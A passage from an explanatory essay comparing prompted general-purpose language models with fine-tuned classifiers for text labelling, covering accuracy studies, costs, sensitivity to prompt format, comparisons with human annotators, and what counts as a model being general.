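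Without any labelled examples, Jev beat the published score or came within half a point of it on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 where the original method had not trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. Jev did best on simple judgments with self-explanatory labels. It sorted scientific papers into 53 fields with 79.0% accuracy, against 70.2% for a model tuned on a few examples. On a test of recognising harmful advice, it scored 78.4 against 96.5. It also fell short on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. Šuppa and Kopčan had picked many of the papers as likely hard cases, so the share of 12 in 46 would not hold for tasks in general. Three similar models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly succeeded and failed on the same test sets.

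They attributed 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name doesn't convey. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev took the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. But stating such conventions in the question raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, so either the conventions matter less than this diagnosis suggests or a sentence or two can't fully explain them.

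### The same labels for both

Most of these comparisons give the fine-tuned model thousands of labels and the prompted model none. Šuppa and Kopčan also ran 13 tests in which every method had the same 500 training labels, plus 376 to 1,000 more for choosing among versions. They measured how much of the gap between Jev's zero-shot score and the published score each method closed. On a test of stance in social media posts, for example, Jev scored 60.7 zero-shot and 77.0 with optimised questions. The published score was 81.2, so optimising the questions closed 80% of the gap.

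| Method | Median share of the gap closed | Tests on which it reached the published score | Median cost of building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev with calibration | 23% | 0 of 13 | $0.04 |
| Jev with optimised questions | 72% | 3 of 13 | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 | 0.37 GPU hours |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% | 6 of 13 | 1.03 GPU hours |

With equal labels, the prompted model and the fine-tuned encoder performed about the same, so much of the encoders' lead in other comparisons may come from the labels rather than from fine-tuning. But the optimised version of Jev is only partly prompted, because a small statistical model trained on the labels turns its answers into the final prediction. Fine-tuning a large generic model, which makes it task-specific, was the most accurate method.

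Šuppa and Kopčan developed their search for good questions partly on test data from 8 of the 13 tests, which could have inflated its results. On the 5 tests they added afterwards by a fixed rule, the search again closed a median of 72% of the gap.

None of the three main comparisons measured how much the prompted model's score depends on layout.

| Comparison | Prompts per task | What the reported variation covers |
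|---|---|---|
| Bucher and Martini | One | Repeated fine-tuning runs |
| Valdes Gonzalez | One template, with and without examples | Repeated fine-tuning runs and identical prompts |
| Šuppa and Kopčan | One, followed by an automatic search | Repeated searches and fine-tuning runs |

Rewording the question raised Jev's score on the hate-speech dataset from 41.9 to 53.2, so the score from one prompt can be well below the score from another. Seleznyov and colleagues found average spreads of 3 to 5 points across formats for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. If the spread is similar for the models in these comparisons, a change of format could reverse the narrow results on SST-2 and DBPedia, but not the 18-point gap on harmful advice.

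### When the labels feed a study

Researchers often label texts to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They ran 18 models on the 37 social science annotation tasks mentioned earlier, with five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both sets of labels.

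They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference where the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. For GPT-4o, the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%. The last two apply only where a real difference exists, so the average over hypotheses with and without a real difference is

(26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2 ≈ 31%.

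Labels assigned at random would give 53%. High accuracy helped but did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time, presumably because the errors were spread unevenly across the groups being compared.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. In 94.4% of cases where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. These figures overstate the effect of rewording the prompt alone, because they come from changing the model as well.

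In a regression, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in wrong conclusions. This doesn't show that prompts hardly matter, because the regression considered only whether the prompt had examples and how detailed it was. It also included accuracy as a separate factor, so the figure leaves out any effect that a prompt has by making the labels more accurate. The prompts varied in wording and content, but not in layout.

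Baumann and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned classifiers, so their results can't show that fine-tuning would be safer. A classifier whose errors differ between groups would distort a comparison in the same way, and its developer also chooses the base model and training settings. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced false positives to around 10%, though such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also controlled false positives, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

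### How steady fine-tuned models are

A fine-tuned model's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of base model. In Bucher and Martini's tests on the Kavanaugh tweets, five models fine-tuned on the same data with default settings ranged from 74% to 94% accuracy. Changing the random seed changed accuracy by only about a point. The 20-point range between models is larger than most of the format spreads that Sclar and colleagues measured.

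Seeds can matter more on hard tasks with few labels. On a test of the order of events in news reports, Šuppa and Kopčan's encoder averaged 30.8 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, while Jev scored 54.4 without any labels. They had tuned the encoder only lightly. When they sent Jev the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed, nearly all of them low-confidence answers.

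New kinds of input are a bigger risk. A classifier trained on hotel reviews might learn that "small" predicts a bad review because guests complain about small rooms, and then misjudge reviews of phones. A test set taken from the same hotel reviews wouldn't reveal the problem. Rogers and Luccioni point out that deployed classifiers keep receiving text with new topics and changing language. In tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, fine-tuned models became less accurate than models given an ordinary prompt when the training data came from a different dataset than the test data. Prompting avoids the risk of learning a training set's quirks, but a prompted model's pre-training data may include the benchmark itself, which would inflate its score. Rogers and Luccioni cite evidence that GPT models do better on older benchmarks than on newer ones.

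Format can matter even after fine-tuning. In the Alignment Forum post *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, Chapman (2024) gave GPT-3.5 unfinished chess games and asked for the next move. Some prompts listed all the moves so far in one block of standard notation. Others put each move in a separate chat message, alternating between the user and the model. Among prompts that almost always produced something in the form of a chess move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%.

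Chapman then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each prompt. This largely removed the differences in results between prompts that showed the game in one block and varied only in their instructions. But the copies that received the game as separate messages still made more illegal moves, and their moves agreed less with those of the one-block copies. The two groups also had different instructions, and the result comes from one old model playing one game. Still, the result suggests that a poor format can limit what fine-tuning achieves, so failure after fine-tuning in one format is weaker evidence than it may seem that a model lacks an ability.

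Chapman trained and tested each copy in the same format, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when the format changes after training. The format shouldn't change in normal use, because a developer fixes it before training. An encoder also needs no instruction or written answer, so most of the choices that go into a prompt disappear, which removes a source of variation between users. But a company that puts a generic model into a product also fixes its prompt, and a typed decision model fixes much of the format for everyone, including the form of the answer. The remaining difference is that training adapts the task-specific model to its format, while someone has to check whether a prompt's format suits the generic model. Neither approach controls the layout of the incoming texts, such as stray line breaks or messages in capitals.

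### What each option costs

Prompting seems to need no labels, but Bucher and Martini point out that professional use needs labelled data for validation either way. To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384 labels.

At 25 cents a label, as in the earlier example, this check costs about $96. The encoder also needs training labels, and 500 of them cost another $125. The cost of running the models comes from Valdes Gonzalez, who used January 2026 prices.

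| | Prompted model | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for validation | about $96 | about $96 |
| 500 training labels | none | $125 |
| Classifying a million film reviews | $843 to $2,120 | $12 to $33 |
| Classifying a million short phrases | $192 to $600 | $5 to $8 |

On film reviews, the encoder saves at least $810 per million, so it recovers the $125 cost of 500 training labels after about 150,000 reviews. But the encoders in that comparison had 25,000 labels, which would cost $6,250 and take nearly 8 million reviews to recover. Breaking even takes more items when the generic model is cheaper. Jev's median price was $50 per million items. At that price, an encoder that costs $10 per million would have to process about 3 million items to recover the $125.

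Fine-tuning took about an hour or less on one GPU, so training compute is a minor expense at this scale. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* likewise identifies labelled data, along with modest expertise, as the main barrier for political scientists.

Upkeep depends on what changes. If a company adds a category to its complaints form, the user of a generic model can rewrite the prompt and validate it again, while the owner of a classifier has to label examples of the new category and retrain. If the provider updates a commercial model, the user has to check the prompt again even though the task is the same. A classifier or an open-weight generic model that runs on the company's own computers doesn't change until somebody retrains it.

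### Which is more dependable when

A fine-tuned model is the safer choice for a stable task with many similar texts, especially if there are hundreds of labels or the labels follow conventions that are hard to describe. It needs enough labelled examples for training and a test set that resembles the texts it will process in use. If the texts change over time, someone has to keep labelling new samples, or the measured accuracy will be out of date.

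Prompting has the advantage when labels are scarce, categories change often, or there are many small tasks that don't each justify a training set. It works best for judgments that are clear from the label's name. Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't tell from a task's description whether its labels were this clear, so the practical test is to try a prompt and compare its answers with human ones. For someone who can't collect even a few hundred labels, a prompted model may be the only option, but its accuracy on that task will be unknown.

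A model that gives usable confidence scores can also answer only the items it is most confident about and leave the rest to people or another model. On three of the six test sets where Jev's accuracy fell below the published figure, it usually reached that figure by answering only the 41% to 87% of items on which it was most confident. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) used a fine-tuned RoBERTa-based model first, to sort survey responses by topic, and passed those with a confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything.

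## Whether sensitivity counts against generality

A model can be sensitive to format and still be general in all four senses. If its accuracy on every task varies between 0.82 and 0.95 depending on the format, some answers change, but accuracy still meets a standard of 0.80 under every format. To argue from sensitivity to a lack of generality, a critic also has to show how far accuracy falls and under which formats.

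### One table, two verdicts

The following invented accuracies are for one model on three tasks. Adequate accuracy, τ, is 0.80.

| | Format A | Format B | Format C | Best | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Task 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Task 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Breadth holds because every task has a format that reaches 0.80. One-interface generality fails because no single format reaches 0.80 on all three tasks. Format A falls short on task 2, B on task 1 and C on task 3. Average generality fails on tasks 1 and 3, and worst-case generality fails on all three.

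A defender of the generic model can say that one set of weights does all three tasks well with no training in between, which is close to what Brown and colleagues claimed for GPT-3. A critic can answer that users have to know to avoid format B on task 1 and format C on task 3, which is task-specific knowledge. Both accept the numbers in the table but disagree about whether to judge the weights with a well-chosen prompt or with whatever prompt a user happens to write.

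The defender can add that choosing a format gives the model very little information. A choice among three formats carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and a choice among 320, as in the search by Sclar and colleagues, at most about 8.3 bits. Nobody could teach a model to translate with 8 bits, so the ability must already be in the weights. The argument is weaker for simple classification, where swapping "yes" and "no" takes only one bit and can raise accuracy from 15% to 85%. It also doesn't account for the effort of finding the right format.

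Whether the model counts as general also depends on τ. At 0.75, average generality holds. At 0.70, format A is adequate for every task, so one-interface generality holds too, and at 0.60 the model is general in all four senses. But if τ is the accuracy of a fine-tuned model that scores 0.92 on each task, even breadth fails. It would still fail if the generic model scored 0.90 under every format.

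### People given the same instructions

If changing the instructions also changes people's answers, and people count as general, then sensitivity alone can't rule out generality. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares people and models directly. The study ran five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on four labelling tasks: rating offensiveness, rating politeness, detecting irony and classifying emotions. Each model answered each item 100 times under each version of the instruction.

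People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, on about a tenth of the texts. Li and colleagues say they used five versions of the instruction per task, though their results list six. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

Li and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the answers under each variant with those under the original instruction. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. It averaged 0.33 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't mean that people were more sensitive, because smaller samples differ more by chance. If half of all people would call a text offensive whatever the instruction, the chance difference in that share between two groups of ten people would have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Between two sets of 100 answers,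 it would be 7 points.

The variation in the divergence is more informative. Its standard deviation was 0.04 for people and 0.16 for models, so the models' answers depended much more on which variant they got. But part of this difference comes from the design, because Li and colleagues chose the variants that moved the models most and least, which widened the spread of the models' figures.

New label sets and label formats shifted the answers of both people and models. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models, but reversing the order still significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and typing errors in the labels changed their emotion labels. Asking people to be careful also changed their emotion labels, but this affected the models much less. The significance tests treat the texts as independent, although each person labelled 20 of them, so they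 may overstate the significance of these effects.

Some of this shared sensitivity is unsurprising, since adding steps to a rating scale changes the available answers, not just the layout. People saw no variants that changed only capitals, punctuation or spacing. The tasks are also subjective, so a shift in the answers isn't necessarily a loss of accuracy. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was the most stable.

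Models and people look less alike on survey questions. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) rewrote Pew Research Center questions in five ways known to sway people. For example, people tend to agree with a statement put to them and to prefer options near the top of a written list. The researchers also tested three changes that should not affect people's answers, which introduced typing errors or rearranged letters within words. None of the nine models tested, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, matched the human pattern on all five biases, and misspellings significantly changed the answers of all nine.

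After training on human feedback, the Llama 2 models tended to react less to the changes that sway people and more to the misspellings, which made this mismatch worse. But Tjuatja and colleagues collected no new answers from people. They support the claim that scrambled letters are harmless by citing research on word recognition, which is about reading such text, not answering surveys written in it.

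Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models questions that have right answers. Both people and models usually answered correctly that soup on the stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but they often failed to answer that soup on the table gets colder. People did much better when the question gave the outcome and asked where the soup was. People averaged 71% overall, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. When a second group of people saw some questions they had failed again, they tended to repeat their mistakes, so inattention doesn't explain the errors. Most of these changes are to content, though moving the blank from the outcome to the place comes close to changing the requested form of the answer.

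A standard of generality that requires complete insensitivity to presentation would therefore exclude people. This is a good reply to someone who infers a lack of general ability from sensitivity alone, but it doesn't help a company choose between a generic model and a fine-tuned classifier, because people's consistency has no bearing on which makes fewer errors.

### What next-word training rewards

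A deeper criticism is that sensitivity follows from how developers train language models. This training mainly rewards predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) infer in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model will do better when the task, the input and the correct output are all common in such text, even on tasks where frequency should not matter.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

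P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a model is decoding a message and isn't quite sure of one letter. The input fits the correct sentence with probability 0.9 and a similar wrong one with probability 0.1, but the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying each probability by the sentence's relative frequency gives 0.9 for the correct sentence and 2.0 for the wrong one, so the wrong one comes out as more likely. McCoy and colleagues saw errors of this kind, such as "a bridge of their own" where the message said "owl". With a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

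In a test of prompt format, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, 39% in lower-case words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). One explanation is that the model's generality covers what is common in its training text and weakens elsewhere. If so, searching for a better prompt means looking for a more common way to present the task, which may not be possible when the task itself is rare.

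The theory's best evidence, however, concerns the probability of the output, and layout is mostly a property of the input. Input probability had a much smaller effect. It affected GPT-4's accuracy in encoding messages in the cipher (21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones), but had no significant effect when GPT-4 reversed word lists, wrote Pig Latin or formed acronyms. In the multiplication test, GPT-4's only significant differences involved alternating capitals, which hardly anyone uses for numbers. The theory applies more naturally to requests for an output format such as JSON, because the format changes how probable the right output is.

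McCoy and colleagues say they are not claiming "fundamental incapabilities", only that some tasks and examples are harder for these models than others. They didn't test people, but suspect that people have most of the same tendencies to a lesser extent. So the paper explains why A(t, f) would vary, but doesn't show that it must fall below any particular τ.

The effects are weaker in later models but have not disappeared. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, though it used far more reasoning on the rare version. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable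 answers to 92% for the most probable.

That model dates from September 2024, so we can't infer the size of the gap in current models from it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that sensitivity has since changed form. Later models may not need carefully made examples, but they can react to the requested output format, the structure of the conversation or the available tools. Romanou and colleagues likewise found that Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly steady under padding but not under noise within words.

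### Right answers to the wrong question

A model might also be insensitive to parts of the prompt that ought to matter. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested this on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates, some with a proper description of the task, some with an irrelevant sentence, and some with a different question, such as whether the text was about sports. They trained most of the models on 4 to 256 examples formatted with each template, and gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt.

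Webson and Pavlick found that models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones, and often as fast with misleading ones. The choice of answer words mattered more. With 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, was 22 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed than when "no" did. They took these results as evidence against the idea that models use instructions as people do.

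A model that sees enough examples can work out the task without the instruction, which can explain part of the result. But T0++, an open model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% on entailment with no examples when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct. It scored the same with one of the proper instructions. If it had answered the grammar question, it would have scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with the other kinds.

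This kind of failure bears on generality more directly than sensitivity to layout does. Take two yes/no tasks that use the same texts but have opposite right answers on every item. A model that ignores the instruction gives the same answer to both questions, so

A(task 1) + A(task 2) = 1,

and at most one of the two accuracies can reach 0.80. Such a model fails even the breadth sense, although its accuracy on each task is perfectly stable across prompts. A low spread can therefore be a bad sign if the prompts include ones that should have changed the answer.

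The best reply comes from testing people. Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% on entailment when the only "instruction" was a complaint about English inflections. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave that prompt to people, who scored 79%, though on examples selected to be easy. On the same examples, T0++ scored 83% and GPT-4 scored 75%. It seems sensible for both people and models to do the obvious task when the instruction is useless.

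People still responded to misleading instructions differently from most models. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored 0 on entailment, because the examples had opposite answers for the two tasks. T0++ and GPT-4 gave the entailment answer every time. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 followed the instruction more often than the other models, but its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

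Half of the original criticism therefore still applies to models from 2023, though GPT-4's results suggest that it applies less to stronger models. Yang and colleagues found signals for the task inside open models, which also suggests that instructions do more than supply familiar words. But ordinary rewording remains a problem. Sadrieh cites work from 2024 in which instruction-tuned models did consistently worse with valid phrasings they had not seen in training.

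### Which formats count as reasonable

Worst-case generality depends on which formats are in the set, because adding a format can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose a model scores below τ on one format in a hundred. A test of 10 random formats has a 10% chance of including such a format, while a test of 320 has a 96% chance. The more thorough tester will probably conclude that the model fails, although a user who picks one format at random has only a 1% chance of picking a bad one.

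One way to draw the line is by use. A format counts in proportion to how often people or programs produce it, which gives a weighted average:

Σ w(f) × A(t, f), where the weights w(f) add up to 1.

In the three-task example, suppose half of all prompts use format A, a tenth use B and the rest use C. The average for task 1 then rises from 0.78 to 0.85, while the average for task 3 falls from 0.77 to 0.75. Alternating capitals would have almost no weight for arithmetic. JSON would have a lot of weight in software and little in conversation.

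Another way is to ask whether a competent person could do the task from the same prompt without trouble. This suits the worst-case sense better, because it admits rare formats without admitting traps. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* applies a similar rule to wording. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each query, and people revised them to keep the meaning and make them read naturally. Llama-2-70B-chat's estimated chance of beating a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo averaged 29.2% over all wordings. It was 54.9% with the best wording of each query and 9.4% with the worst.

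This is a stricter test than the worst-case sense used here, because the worst wording could differ from query to query. A model that fails a different question under each format can have the same accuracy under all of them, yet its worst score on each of those questions is zero. Taking the lowest of eleven scores for each query also picks up random variation in the model's answers and in the judge's verdicts. Llama would have scored 9.4% overall under a single prompt style only if that style gave the lowest score on every query.

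Narrowing the set of formats doesn't always give a model worst-case generality. In the three-task example, each format falls short on some task, so even a set of one format fails if it applies to every task. A defender would have to let the reasonable formats differ by task, which requires someone to know which formats go with which task.

### Average or worst case

Someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question doesn't test formats first, so their chance of a right answer is the weighted average, if the question is typical of the task. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* argues for judging models by the worst case here, because users can't be expected to master prompt writing and have no labelled data for a one-off query. Those are good reasons not to judge a model by its best prompt, but they don't make the worst prompt likely. The worst case matters more when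 a mistake would be serious and the user couldn't recognise it, as with a question about drug doses.

A benchmark should normally report the average score over a fixed, published set of formats, along with the spread. The minimum is a poor basis for ranking models because it depends heavily on how many formats the tester tried. The choice of measure affects results. Mizrahi and colleagues found that models built on LLaMA were competitive with those built on T5, an older Google model, when each had its best instruction, but tended to fall behind when scores were averaged across instructions. A safety evaluation may need the best score instead of the average.

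For an automated pipeline, accuracy under its one fixed prompt matters most. But the layout of incoming documents can still vary, so worst-case accuracy across layouts matters too. Suppose a pipeline processes 10,000 invoices with 90% accuracy, except for 200 from one supplier, whose layout lowers accuracy to 60%. Overall accuracy is still 89.4%, but the pipeline gets 80 of that supplier's invoices wrong instead of 20. It will keep making errors at that rate until someone checks accuracy separately for each supplier.
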